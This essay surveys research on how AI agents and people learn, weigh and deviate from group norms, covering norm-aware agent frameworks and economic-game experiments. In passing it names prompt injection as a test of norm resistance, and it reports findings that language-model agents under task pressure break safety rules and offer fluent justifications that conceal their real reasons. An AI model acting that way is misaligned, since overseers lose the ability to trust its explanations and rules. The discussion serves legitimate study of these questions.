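In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) proposes three tests of whether an AI agent has internalised a norm or is only following instructions. They are based on the sociologist Talcott Parsons's idea that people who have internalised a norm find it satisfying to conform. Ruan has not run the tests.

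The first is whether the agent resists pressure to break the norm, including prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in text the agent reads. Its resistance should depend on how thoroughly it learned the norm before its release, not on how the instructions are formatted. An agent that merely complies should give up the norm quickly once the person who trained it is absent.

The second test is whether the agent behaves consistently in situations unlike those in its training. Experiments in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) give some reason to doubt that agents do. When a rule was imperative, five language models complied at least 93% of the time, whatever the fine. When compliance was discretionary and there was no fine, two of the models never complied, and the most compliant did so 52% of the time. Large fines raised the rates to between 71% and 100%.

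This looks more like obedience to orders and incentives than internalisation, although a discretionary rule may not have seemed like much of a norm. When the rule was only informational, a small fine reduced compliance in four of the five models. Kimi K2.5, for example, complied 93% of the time without a fine and 40% with a small one, perhaps because the fine made breaking the rule look like something it could pay for.

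Ruan's third test is whether the agent responds differently to a normative objection, such as "we don't do that here", than to arbitrary pressure. The preliminary evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents responded selectively to replies that enforced norms. The effect was statistically clear in a sample of 5,712 but very small, with a correlation of about 0.09, or less than 1% of the variation in behaviour. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* also found that, in every model tested, pressure from a community, an industry or the media produced more compliance than government regulation did. Models therefore respond to where pressure comes from, but this doesn't show they can distinguish a legitimate objection from an arbitrary one.

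An agent could also pass the third test only because it wants acceptance. It might respond strongly to "we don't do that here" and still ignore the norm when alone. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) distinguishes conforming to gain acceptance or avoid rejection from conforming because other people's views are informative, and notes that few earlier experiments separated the two.

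The first two tests can't show where a norm came from. An agent whose developer trained it never to litter could pass both without learning anything from the other visitors. To show that an agent had internalised the other visitors' norm, researchers would also have to test it before it joined them and again after it left.

If agents failed all three tests, Ruan's proposals for governing them would no longer rely on internalised norms. Institutions would have to enforce compliance from outside, partly by holding the agents' human owners accountable.

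## Judging the group's norm by one's own values

An agent could instead check each group norm it infers against its own values and follow only the norms that are consistent with them. If a norm conflicts with its values, the agent can break the norm, explain the conflict, or try to get the group to change the norm.

The main argument for such a check is that groups can have bad norms. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, argue that agents that learn norms from existing behaviour risk perpetuating unethical ones, because the fact that people do something doesn't mean they ought to. They criticise Oldenburg and Tan's method, among others. An agent using that method could correctly infer the norm of early marriage that Bicchieri mentions but, unlike an agent that valued protecting children, would have no grounds for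 objecting to it.

Another argument applies to agents that act for somebody, such as an assistant that decides when its user's phone should ring. Singh argues in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* that a responsible agent must accommodate the desires and attitudes of its own users and, through other agents, those of their users. An assistant that adopted the norms of every group it joined could end up working against its own user. But it must also consider the other agents' users, so its user's wish to litter isn't enough to decide whether it should help.

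An agent that judges its group's norms by its own values has to respect those norms but deviate from them when blind compliance would make things worse. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (Singh and Singh, 2023) proposes judging a deviation by three kinds of claims from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas: objective, subjective and practical. These roughly concern whether the agent has its facts right, whether it is sincere, and whether the act is justified.

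### Fixed orders of priority

The simplest way to let values overrule norms is to rank them in advance. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) divides an agent's reasoning into beliefs, obligations, intentions left over from earlier decisions, and desires. Each component contains if-then rules. The agent first applies all the belief rules it can. It then applies one rule from the next component in its order and returns to its beliefs to work out what follows. It skips any rule whose conclusion contradicts something it has already concluded, so earlier components overrule later ones.

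Four components can be ordered in 24 ways, but Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that put beliefs first, because an agent whose desires overrule its beliefs is prone to wishful thinking. They call an agent "social" if its obligations overrule its desires, and "selfish" if its desires overrule its obligations.

In one example, an agent intends to go to a conference, and a secretary has already booked it an expensive flight. The agent has an obligation not to spend too much on the trip, so it would now have to stay in a cheap hotel, but it would like a better one.

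| Step | Social agent (beliefs, intentions, obligations, desires) | Selfish agent (beliefs, intentions, desires, obligations) |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The flight is expensive. | The flight is expensive. |
| Intentions | Go to the conference. | Go to the conference. |
| Third component | Don't spend too much. | Stay in a good hotel. |
| Back to beliefs | The hotel must therefore be cheap. | Nothing new follows. |
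| Fourth component | The agent skips its desire for a good hotel. | The agent drops its obligation to save money. |

(The published rules seem to need one more belief for the selfish agent, namely that an expensive flight and a good hotel together cost too much. Without it, the agent could book both and still conclude that it had kept to its budget.)

The labels can mislead when a norm is bad. An agent that refuses to enforce a cruel norm because it wants to protect the victim counts as selfish here. A personal norm is also hard to place in this scheme. It could be a desire, but it could also be an obligation, since Broersen and colleagues allow the obligations component to contain personal obligations as well as social ones. If it is an obligation, a clash between a personal norm and a group norm is a conflict within one component, which the order of the components can't resolve. Their example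 of such a conflict is someone who is obliged to be both honest and polite.

The paper offers two ways to resolve such conflicts. The designer can give every rule its own rank, or the agent can work out several complete outcomes and let a separate component choose one. The paper lists six ways of choosing, including picking at random, and states that they all have drawbacks.

Working out complete outcomes can, however, reveal consequences that an agent would miss if it compared only the conflicting tasks. Suppose Al has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris, and also has to tell Bob if he doesn't intend to do Bob's task. The task may be trivial, but failing to tell Bob could make Al look unreliable.

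A fixed order also stays the same however much is at stake. In *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025), a human controller can change how strictly an agent complies, for example to allow riskier behaviour during an urgent rescue. *BOID* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) describes BOID*, a later development of BOID that is part of a project to make explicit why an agent adopts and prioritises its goals.

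### A weight between values and norms

An agent can also compromise between its values and the group's norm, as agents do in Gavrilets's model. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues, 2020) modelled this with the ultimatum game. A proposer demands part of a sum of money, here 1,000 units, and offers the rest to a responder. If the responder rejects the split, neither gets anything.

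The proposer's values determine one possible demand. The more it values fairness over wealth, the closer this demand is to half. The proposer can't see what other proposers do, so it infers the norm from the replies it gets. Its norm-based demand is halfway between the highest demand that responders have accepted and the lowest they have rejected. It then combines the two:

$$\text{demand} = w \times \text{value-based demand} + (1-w) \times \text{norm-based demand}$$

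Suppose a proposer's values favour an equal split of 500, and responders have accepted 600 and rejected 800. Its norm-based demand is 700. It demands 650 if it gives its values a weight of 0.25, and 550 if the weight is 0.75.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues assume that an agent's own norms follow from its values, so the two should be consistent. A conflict can arise when an agent copies other agents' norms without copying the values behind them. Their example is someone who works overtime because coworkers do, although it goes against that person's own values. The long hours may fit the coworkers' values, such as money or promotion.

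The model also shows how hard it is to infer an agent's values from its behaviour. A proposer with a value-based demand of 600 and a weight of 0.5 would also demand 650 in the example. An observer could distinguish the two by taking the responder's role and rejecting the 650. The rejection would lower the norm-based demand to 625, so the first proposer would next demand about 594 and the second about 613. In the researchers' tests, this kind of probing and "what if" questions both made the estimates more certain, and the questions needed fewer interactions.

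They also fitted the model to a dataset of 5,950 human demands and replies. The best-fitting average weight on values was −0.6, outside the intended range of 0 to 1, with a wide spread. If negative weights count as zero, about 70% of the simulated players followed the norm alone. But this is weak evidence about people, because the simulated players didn't match them closely. By the tenth round, the simulated players demanded 647 on average, while real people demanded 584.

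### Deciding when a deviation is legitimate

A weight doesn't distinguish a good reason for breaking a norm from a strong wish to break it. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) gives language-model agents a separate test of legitimacy. The agent considers whether compliance would cause real harm, whether the violation is the smallest that would help, and whether any compliant action would work as well. It then scores the legitimacy of breaking the rule from 1 to 100. A language model sets each agent's threshold from the agent's character description. If the score is below that threshold, the agent must comply, however much it would gain from a violation.

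The researchers tested this in a simulated town with traffic lights. When a fire broke out in a café, agents with the test, running on GPT-4o, chose to break the traffic rules blocking their escape at 81% of their opportunities. Ordinary agents did so at 12%, largely because their program gave a fire about the same importance as a red light. The agents with the test also broke unrelated rules less often (2% compared with 31%).

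In another scenario, agents who were 15 minutes late for a meeting saw other people jaywalk. The agents with the test also jaywalked 4% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary agents. Without the legitimacy threshold, the rate was 39%, so the threshold accounted for much of the difference.

These were fairly easy cases, because almost everybody agrees that fleeing a fire justifies crossing on red and being late doesn't. Yehia and colleagues wrote the rules themselves and didn't test contested reasons or conflicting authorities. During the fire, agents told by traffic officers to hold back obeyed 94% of the time, even when they judged a violation legitimate, which is desirable only if the officers are right.

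### Explaining a deviation to others

An agent that breaks a norm for a good reason may still be sanctioned, because onlookers can't see the reason. *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context*, by Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, presents Poros, a framework in which the agent tells them. Each agent decides whether its user's phone should ring. If it lets the phone ring during a meeting, it tells the people nearby who is calling and whether the call is urgent. Their agents then consider what they would have done in the same situation and sanction the ringing only if they would have kept the phone silent. They can also refine the norm, for example by adding "unless they are urgent" to "ignore calls during meetings".

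Ajmeri and colleagues simulated societies of 250 and 1,000 agents that gave everyone's interests equal weight. The agents' actions were judged compliant with the norms 82–83% of the time with explanations, compared with 61–64% with sanctions alone. The average payoff per call, counting the caller, the user and the neighbours, was also nearly twice as high with explanations.

Part of that gain comes from how the payoffs are set. A neighbour in a library normally loses a point when a phone rings, but in the Poros runs, a neighbour who accepts the explanation gains one. People may well mind an interruption less once they understand the reason for it, but few enjoy it.

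Explanations helped much less in a society where agents cared more about their neighbours than about themselves, raising the share of favourable judgments only from 41% to 48%. These agents ignored calls they should have answered because they weren't willing enough to deviate from the norm, and better explanations couldn't make them more willing.

Poros agents always reveal the circumstances, even when these are private. The paper mentions a father who might prefer to say his son is in hospital when the son is in drug rehabilitation. It leaves the effects of such white lies to future work.

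Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh (2022), in *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms*, had agents explain their actions by citing norms. An agent might say that it answered a call because it always answers urgent calls and calls from family. Onlookers considered the norm the agent broke and any of the cited norms that they held themselves. With explanations, the share of actions that others saw as compliant rose from 56% to 89% in a society that weighed everyone's interests equally.

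The norms that emerged are less reassuring. Without explanations, the agents settled on cautious norms, such as answering urgent calls and calls from people they knew, but with explanations they settled on answering every call. They accepted so many excuses that the norm of keeping phones silent in libraries and meetings effectively disappeared.

### Giving reasons that fit the listener's values

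*Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) presents Exanna, a framework that adds values to the explanations agents give for their choices. Suppose Bella doesn't wear a mask at the office during a pandemic. Masks aggravate her eczema, and the office has no infection risk. Her colleague Alice cares about health, so Bella needs to mention only the lack of risk and can keep her skin condition private. An Exanna agent includes a private fact in its explanation only if the fact relates to its own values or the listener's. The listener updates its beliefs and accepts the explanation if it would now make the same choice.

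The simulation had 200 agents who moved between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital, and chose whether to wear masks. Half valued only freedom, which here meant following their own preferences, and the other half valued only health. Tzeng and colleagues compared three societies. In the first, agents shared everything they knew. In the second, they shared the rules behind their decisions, and in the third, they gave Exanna's selective explanations. Each society was simulated ten times, with 30,000 steps per run.

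| Average result | Share everything | Share rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social experience (−3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Explanations accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Private information withheld | 0% | Almost 0% | 25% |
| Deviation from own goals (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Social experience combines an agent's payoff from its own action with the feedback it gets from others. Exanna's advantage is statistically clear but modest, and listeners still rejected two in five explanations.

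In all three societies, every norm that emerged was to wear a mask. These norms applied among colleagues at the office or the hospital. Some applied even when there was no infection risk and the agent preferred not to wear a mask. One norm that emerged only with Exanna was to wear a mask at the hospital when with a colleague who valued freedom.

Much of the improvement under Exanna came from freedom-loving agents giving way, and not mainly from agents breaking norms for the sake of their values. The freedom-loving agents at first received more negative feedback than their counterparts in the other societies, and some soon began to act against their own goals. Tzeng and colleagues measured their average deviation from those goals as 0.09, compared with 0.06 in each of the other societies. Their payoff from their own actions fell slightly, while health-minded agents had fewer unmasked agents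 to object to.

Few people value only one thing, so the researchers also gave each agent a weight of 0.7 on its main value and 0.3 on the other. Exanna's social experience fell to 0.65, because an agent that goes without a mask gains freedom but also worries about its health. Deviation from goals doubled to 0.25, because the options were closer in value and agents changed their decisions more easily. Exanna kept its advantage in social experience, as the other two societies fell further, to 0.53 and 0.52.

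### Changing the norm

An agent with better values might also change what the group does. Woodgate and colleagues built agents that follow maximin, the philosopher John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. Four agents collect berries in a garden where some plots are more productive than others, and they can throw berries to one another. An agent gets a bonus of 0.4 for improving the position of the worst-off, and a penalty of 0.4 for failing to do so when it could have. Its rewards for finding and eating berries are smaller than those of ordinary agents, to keep the comparison fair.

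These agents developed stronger norms of sharing, such as throwing a berry when they were healthy with berries to spare and a neighbour was doing badly. The worst-off agent's well-being averaged 10.8, compared with 7.2 among ordinary agents. Inequality halved, and total well-being rose from 51.5 to 59.8. The number of berries eaten didn't rise significantly, so the improvement came mostly from how the berries were distributed.

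However, all four agents started with the same principle, so the experiment supports giving a whole society good values. It doesn't test whether one agent with good values can reform a society that lacks them.

### Values are hard to specify

Building such agents requires expressing fairness in numbers. Maximin is only one principle of fairness. Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge that different principles can favour different actions, and that a single principle can lead to counterintuitive results or to no decision at all. They suggest using several principles to examine a problem from different perspectives. This would make one bad principle less likely to determine the agent's decision, but the agent would need a way to resolve conflicts between principles.

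An agent that learns a user's values from behaviour may get them wrong because different values can produce the same action, as in the ultimatum game. Asking the user helps. The user's values may also be worse than the group's norms, and an agent that judges the norms by those values will then reject good ones.

An agent with the right values may still use them as an excuse. According to *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), language-model agents usually cite the safety rules to explain their decisions when pressure is low. Under pressure to complete a task, they increasingly justify what they have already decided to do by treating urgency or necessity as more important than the rules. Their explanations stay fluent but reveal less about the real reasons. This is a serious problem for PAVE, which uses necessity as one of its tests, and for Exanna, whose listeners evaluate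 an explanation without checking whether it is the true one.

### Private judgment can undo coordination

Many norms are useful because people can rely on them. If each driver decides whether the circumstances justify ignoring a red light, other drivers can no longer rely on a green light. This can apparently happen even when agents explain every deviation and onlookers judge the explanations honestly, as with the phones that ended up ringing everywhere.

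PAVE lets agents deviate from a norm only in narrow circumstances. They broke the rule that blocked their escape and obeyed it again about four steps after leaving the danger area. Values also rarely give anyone a reason to break a pure convention, such as keeping to the right on a footpath, so the risk of deviation is greatest for norms that require sacrifice.

A more ambitious reply moves the judgment from the individual to the group. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, base ethics on the governance of the whole system of people and software. The system's norms should reflect the values of those affected, and agents should be accountable for what they do. An agent that objected to a norm could then press for a new one that everybody would follow. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*,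 describe the goal as an equilibrium in which members' values and the system's norms align. Reaching it would involve both revising the norms and influencing members' values, and it wouldn't last, because members come and go and their values change.

Governance of this kind requires time and a procedure that dissenters can use. A parent whose neighbours expect her to marry off her daughter this year may have neither, and an agent acting for her would have to decide before the norm changed.

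## Do personal norms guide people apart from social norms?

A parent who thinks early marriage is wrong may still marry off her daughter because the neighbours expect it, in which case her personal norm has not affected what she does. If most people behave like this, there is little point in modelling them as weighing their own norms against the group's, or as judging the group's norm by their values. Bicchieri predicts that people follow their normative expectations and not their personal normative beliefs, which implies that they often do behave like this. A personal norm might also be just a copy of the group's norm, or an excuse people make up after acting. To find out whether personal norms guide people, researchers need to study those whose own norms differ from what they think society approves of, and see which norm they follow.

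### Ratings and choices four weeks apart

Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, did this with 250 people in Cologne. Participants first went online and rated every possible action in four games on a six-point scale from very inappropriate to very appropriate. They did this once according to their own opinion, regardless of what others thought, and once according to society's opinion. For the second task they earned 30 cents whenever their answer matched the most common one. About four weeks later they came to a laboratory and played the same games for money, which nobody had told them they would do:

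- In the dictator game, a player divides €10 with a stranger who has no say.
- In the dictator game with tax, a player divides €12, but the stranger receives only 60% of whatever the player sends.
- In the ultimatum game, the researchers looked at the smallest share of €10 that a responder would accept.
- In the third-party punishment game, an onlooker with €5 can spend €1 or €2 to take €3 or €6 away from a player who has divided €10 with somebody else.

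A participant's two ratings of an action were usually similar, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.76, but they differed in about half of all cases. Some of these differences are probably slips, since people who answer the same question twice may also pick neighbouring points on a scale. But the differences also leaned in one direction in the dictator game, where participants thought that keeping money was more acceptable than they believed society did. In a further sample of 160 people, participants were instead stricter than they believed society to be when the recipient was a charity or when players could earn more by lying about a die roll.

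Bašić and Verrina then estimated how much each consideration influenced choices, using the utility function

$$U = \beta\pi + \gamma S + \delta P$$

where π is the player's earnings in euros, and S and P are the social and personal ratings of the action, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Across the four games, when players chose in private, β was 0.44, γ was 0.51 and δ was 0.93. One step up the six-point scale is 0.4 units, so one step in the personal rating made an action as attractive as an extra 84 cents would, and one step in the social rating was worth 46 cents.

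Other participants learned at the start that they would later have to stand up, give their first name and read out what they had chosen. The table compares the weights in private and in public. (These come from a joint estimate, so the private weights differ slightly from those above.)

| Game | Personal norm, private | Personal norm, public | Social norm, private | Social norm, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
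| Dictator | 1.42 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 2.06 |
| Dictator with tax | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 1.21 |
| Ultimatum | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Third-party punishment | 0.75 | 1.12 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| All four | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 1.12 |

An audience roughly tripled the overall weight of social norms but had no significant effect on the weight of personal norms. The increase for social norms was statistically clear in the two dictator games but not in the other two games.

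I think of two rough thermometers in one room here: 

both would help to predict who puts on a jumper, even though the room has only one temperature. In the same way, the two ratings could both predict behaviour if they were imprecise measures of a single opinion. But an audience should then have changed both weights in much the same way, and it clearly changed only one. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the two norms are distinct.

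The results don't fit Bicchieri's prediction very well. Participants gave their personal norms more weight than social norms in private, and about equal weight even in public. When choices were private, leaving personal norms out of the model worsened its fit about four times as much as leaving out social norms, while for public choices the two omissions worsened it about equally.

A wish to act consistently with earlier answers doesn't seem to explain the result. Participants had answered more than 80 questions four weeks before, and the result held when Bašić and Verrina excluded those who remembered the online session well. A wish to impress the experimenters doesn't seem to explain it either. In another experiment, Bašić and Verrina paid some participants in a way that prevented anyone from linking a choice to a name or a face, and personal norms still predicted behaviour.

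Participants earned money only for their answers about society, which could have led them to answer those questions more carefully. Fallucchi and colleagues note in *Incentivizing social norm elicitation* that rewards may also help people understand that the task is to match others' responses, not to give their own view. If the unrewarded answers about personal norms were less careful, the estimates would tend to understate the influence of those norms.

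### One contribution to a public good

Bašić and Verrina asked participants what society approves of but not what they expected others to do. Catola, D'Alessandro and colleagues asked about both in *Personal norms in the online public good game* (2021). They put 164 people in the UK into anonymous groups of four and gave each person ten tokens. Each token contributed earned 0.6 tokens for every group member, including the contributor. Contributors therefore lost 0.4 tokens for each one they gave, but if all four gave everything, each would end up with 24 tokens instead of 10.

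About 65% of participants contributed exactly what they said one ought to contribute. Only 26% contributed what they expected others to give, and 25% what they thought others considered right. In a regression with all three answers, the personal norm had a weight of 0.99, the empirical expectation 0.62 and the normative expectation −0.29. The negative weight probably reflects how much the three answers overlap, since it was close to zero when the regression left out the empirical expectation.

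However, participants stated their norms after contributing, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. To check this, Catola and colleagues asked another 104 people the same questions without having them play, and found no significant differences between the two groups' answers. But this comparison could miss such justification. If players each called their own contribution right, whether it was three tokens or eight, their answers as a group could still look the same as those of people who never played. The four-week gap in Cologne deals with this problem much better.

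### Five weeks of a shared resource

Neither experiment shows what happens to a personal norm when people see others ignore it day after day. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a common-pool game that students in Spain and China played once a day for 35 days. The design planned for 150 participants in each version of the game. A computer put them into new groups of six every day, so nobody could build a reputation within a group.

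Each participant received 30 points a day and chose how many to use to extract from a shared resource. Under the payoffs in the instructions, the group did best if all six people used 14 points, which earned each of them about 128. If five people used 14, the sixth could earn about 201 by using all 30. In the self-interested equilibrium, where nobody could gain by changing only their own choice, each person used 24 points and earned about 79.

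Before choosing, participants stated how many points a member of the group should use, how many they expected the others to use, and how many they thought the others considered right. In one version of the game, they also saw a daily message that total profit was highest if everyone used 14 points. The table shows where the averages settled, which the researchers estimated by fitting curves to the daily data.

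| Version | Action | Personal norm | Normative expectation | Empirical expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, no message | 21.6 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 21.0 |
| Spain, message | 21.7 | 17.2 | 17.8 | 20.4 |
| China, no message | 23.9 | 20.4 | 22.5 | 24.0 |
| China, message | 22.8 | 16.3 | 20.7 | 22.5 |

Without a message, Gavrilets's model predicts that all four numbers will end up at 24. Empirical expectations followed actions closely, but personal norms settled about four points below them. More time would probably not have closed this gap. In Spain without the message, personal norms moved halfway to their final level in about two days, while actions took more than five.

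The gap between what people took and what they said was right also counts against the idea that personal norms are only excuses. People who wanted to justify taking 22 points a day could have said that 22 was right, but the Spanish participants kept saying about 17 on average.

Some of the stated norms may be too high because the instructions described extraction as putting points into a "Common Account". That sounds generous, but in this game it was selfish, so a participant who misunderstood might have named a high number as the right one.

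Gavrilets and colleagues estimated the weights in the model separately for each participant and averaged them. In both countries, personal norms and empirical expectations had the largest average weights, while material payoffs and normative expectations had the smallest, though all four mattered. As in the public good game, what people expected others to do influenced them more than what they thought others approved of. The estimates for individuals are rough, because each rests on at most 35 choices and the four influences are often correlated.

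Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the version with the message, personal norms were the main influence for only 22 of 142 Spanish participants and 20 of 103 Chinese participants. Another 44 Spaniards mostly did what they expected others to do. For everyone else, no single influence dominated.

### Changing opinions more than behaviour

In China, the message lowered the final personal norm by about four points but extraction by only about one. In Spain, it had almost no effect on average extraction. The message also made personal norms less influential, and Gavrilets and colleagues' supplement suggests a reason. Participants who gave their personal norms little weight were more likely to adopt the message's 14 points as their norm, apparently because it was easy to agree with a norm they had no intention of acting on.

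This makes it harder to treat a stated norm as a cause of behaviour. If all stated norms had as much influence as the average weights suggest, changing them by four points should have changed extraction more than it did.

Gavrilets's model had also predicted that a message promoting restraint could make people extract more. It had this effect on some Spanish participants, though not on average. Before the game, everyone took a test in which the rule was to put balls into a blue bucket, although the yellow one paid twice as much. Spaniards who mostly broke this rule extracted more when they saw the message, and so did those classed as individualists by another test. Rule-followers and more prosocial participants extracted less, so the average hardly changed. In China, the message reduced extraction among individualists too.

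Chinese participants extracted more than Spanish ones in both versions. They also relied more on what they saw others do when judging what others thought and would do next, and without the message they projected their own norms onto others less. The researchers connect this with stronger conformity in China. Payoffs don't seem to explain the higher extraction, because they had less weight in China. The difference in the weight of personal norms was not statistically significant.

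Two groups of students are weak evidence about two countries, and these groups also differed in other ways. About 77% of the Chinese participants were women, compared with 56% of the Spanish participants, and Chinese women who saw the message extracted more than Chinese men did.

### Stubborn participants and conditional compliers

The model predicts that norms will converge because it assumes that everybody keeps revising them, but some participants hardly did. Gavrilets and colleagues call people *stubborn* if they changed their personal norm no more than twice during the experiment. Without the message, 32 of 141 Spanish participants and 9 of 123 Chinese participants were stubborn. On average, these participants thought that about 15 points was right, even though they saw others use far more every day.

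Participants with fixed personal norms didn't always act on them. Among these participants, the Spanish ones followed their norms and extracted less than others, while the Chinese ones gave their norms little weight and extracted about as much as everybody else. A parent who objects to early marriage but goes along with it would resemble the Chinese group, and an observer who saw only her behaviour wouldn't know that she objected.

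The researchers attribute the low average norm to stubborn participants, but stubbornness can explain only part of it. If everyone else's norm had risen to 24, the average would have been about 22 in Spain and 23 in China, well above the actual 17.4 and 20.4. Many people who did revise their norms must also have stopped short of what they and others were doing. So besides a few inflexible agents, a model needs something that holds back the norms of flexible agents, perhaps a lasting sense of what would be fair or best for the group.

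In the version with the message, 19 Spanish and 9 Chinese participants were *conditional compliers*, who extracted less than average in the first eight rounds, then at least 20% more than average in the last eight. They seem to have followed the message until they noticed that others were ignoring it. Someone who cared only about earnings would have done the reverse, because extraction pays best while others hold back.

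The Spanish conditional compliers also changed their minds about what was right, which caused a jump in the average personal norm halfway through the experiment. Without them, the final personal norm in that version would have been 15.7 instead of 17.2. Their personal norms depended on the group, since they apparently thought restraint was right only as long as enough others practised it. The model can't reproduce such a sudden switch, because its agents respond to others in proportion to what they see.

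### When the group can lose everything

In the common-pool game, participants had to work out for themselves what a fair amount was. Gavrilets and colleagues also analysed two earlier experiments in Spain, from 2018 and 2020, in which the fair amount was obvious. Groups of six received 100 points per person each day for 28 days. A group had to contribute at least 300 points in total, so the fair share was 50 each. If it did, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they risked losing all of that day's points. The risk was 90% for two weeks and 60% for the other two, in either order. If nobody contributed, each person could expect to keep 10 points a day at the higher risk and 40 at the lower one, so everyone was better off if all contributed 50.

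Personal norms had the largest weight in these experiments, and material payoffs usually had the smallest. Both personal norms and normative expectations mattered more than in the common-pool game. The researchers think this is because the right choice was clearer and selfishness had more serious consequences.

When the risk rose halfway through, contributions and both kinds of expectation suddenly increased, but personal norms didn't. When the risk fell, personal norms declined along with contributions and expectations. Personal norms were therefore steadier than behaviour, but changing circumstances could still weaken them.

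About 30% of participants were stubborn, and most of them thought 50 points was right. They usually contributed less than others because they refused to make up for those who gave too little. A firm personal norm of fairness can therefore make someone less helpful to the group when the group needs some members to do more than their share.

Asking participants about their norms before they chose seems not to have affected their choices much. In the common-pool game, the norm questions always came first, which could have reminded participants to follow their norms, much as seeing an accomplice litter drew people's attention to the floor in Cialdini and colleagues' parking garage experiment. In the collective-risk games, the order was random, and contributions did not differ significantly when the questions came first.

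### Other reasons to comply in private

Someone who follows a rule in private may still be following a social norm. *Perceived legitimacy of normative expectations motivates compliance with social norms* argues that people can comply when nobody is watching because they consider others' expectations legitimate. A visitor alone in the park might use the bin because she thinks the regulars are entitled to expect it, even if she sees no harm in litter herself. Her behaviour would look the same as that of someone with a personal norm against littering.

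She might also respect rules as such, a motive that *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) describes as controversial. The bucket test measures something close to this motive. The rule was to put balls into the blue bucket. It served no purpose, and participants lost 5 cents for each ball they put there, but on average Spanish participants in the common-pool game put in 57% of their balls and Chinese participants 62%. Probably few of them already had a personal norm about which bucket to use.

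None of these experiments changed people's personal norms alone and then measured what they did, so they are better evidence that personal norms predict behaviour than that they cause it. The stakes were also low: the ten tokens in the public good game were together worth 25 pence, and the common-pool players earned less than a euro a day on average, apart from a lottery for a few larger payments. People may find it easier to follow their own norms when doing so costs them so little. The players also had little reason to fear disapproval, since they were mostly anonymous and, except in some of the Cologne games, could not punish one another while they played. The public games in Cologne suggest that a parent whose neighbours will remember her decision for years would give the neighbours' norm considerably more weight.

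## Can AI agents learn a group's norms by watching others?

Participants in these experiments usually had some idea beforehand of what society approves of. A software agent that joins an unfamiliar workplace or online forum may have none, and it can't compare the group's norms with its own until it infers them. In *Alignment is social*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2025) argues that developers should build AI systems that can keep up with a society's changing norms, rather than rely on extracting people's values and embedding them in the systems. "Human values are not ground truth, they are the equilibrium," Hadfield says in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. An equilibrium here is a pattern that lasts because of how the members of a group respond to one another.

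The fullest statement of this view is *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), an essay by Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It argues that AI agents need *normative competence*, the ability to infer socially enforced expectations from interaction and adapt to them. A competent agent notices sanctions, works out which behaviour provoked them, and acts differently next time.

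The main argument is that nobody can write down in advance what an agent should do in every situation. Suppose an AI agent chooses suppliers for a large shop, and a supplier's salesperson sends emails that insult a racial group. Some communities would expect the shop to buy elsewhere, while others would consider the salesperson's opinions irrelevant to business. An agent that valued both respect and free speech would still have to find out which this community puts first.

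The essay measures competence by comparing an agent with one that knows every community's norms from the start. The smaller the gap between their results, the more competent the agent. If an agent can learn a rule only by breaking it and getting punished, some gap will always remain.

### Rules that don't follow from values

The case for competence is strongest where a group enforces rules that no general value would predict. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule important if one agent's compliance directly benefits others, and silly if it doesn't. A park's norm against littering is important in this sense. If the park's regulars also scolded anyone who walked anticlockwise round the fountain, that norm would be silly, even if they took it seriously.

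The main example is the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. An AI system with the goal of making a working arrow might skip the smoke and use any feathers it found. But the Awá mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

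Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think groups have silly rules partly because members can use them to learn whether others are still willing to enforce the important ones. In their model, two group members, a potential victim and a bystander, meet an outsider who may break a rule. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise, so membership is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses, but still learns whether the bystander is a punisher. If 90% of encounters involve silly rules, members observe ten bystanders for every important encounter instead of one.

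The researchers simulated groups of 100 in which 60% were punishers but the members had become unsure of this. When punishers could signal their willingness to punish at very little loss to themselves, about three quarters of the groups in which 90% of the rules were silly survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members left on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When only 40% were punishers, so members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. But if members were already confident that most others were punishers, silly rules were only a burden and made groups more likely to collapse.

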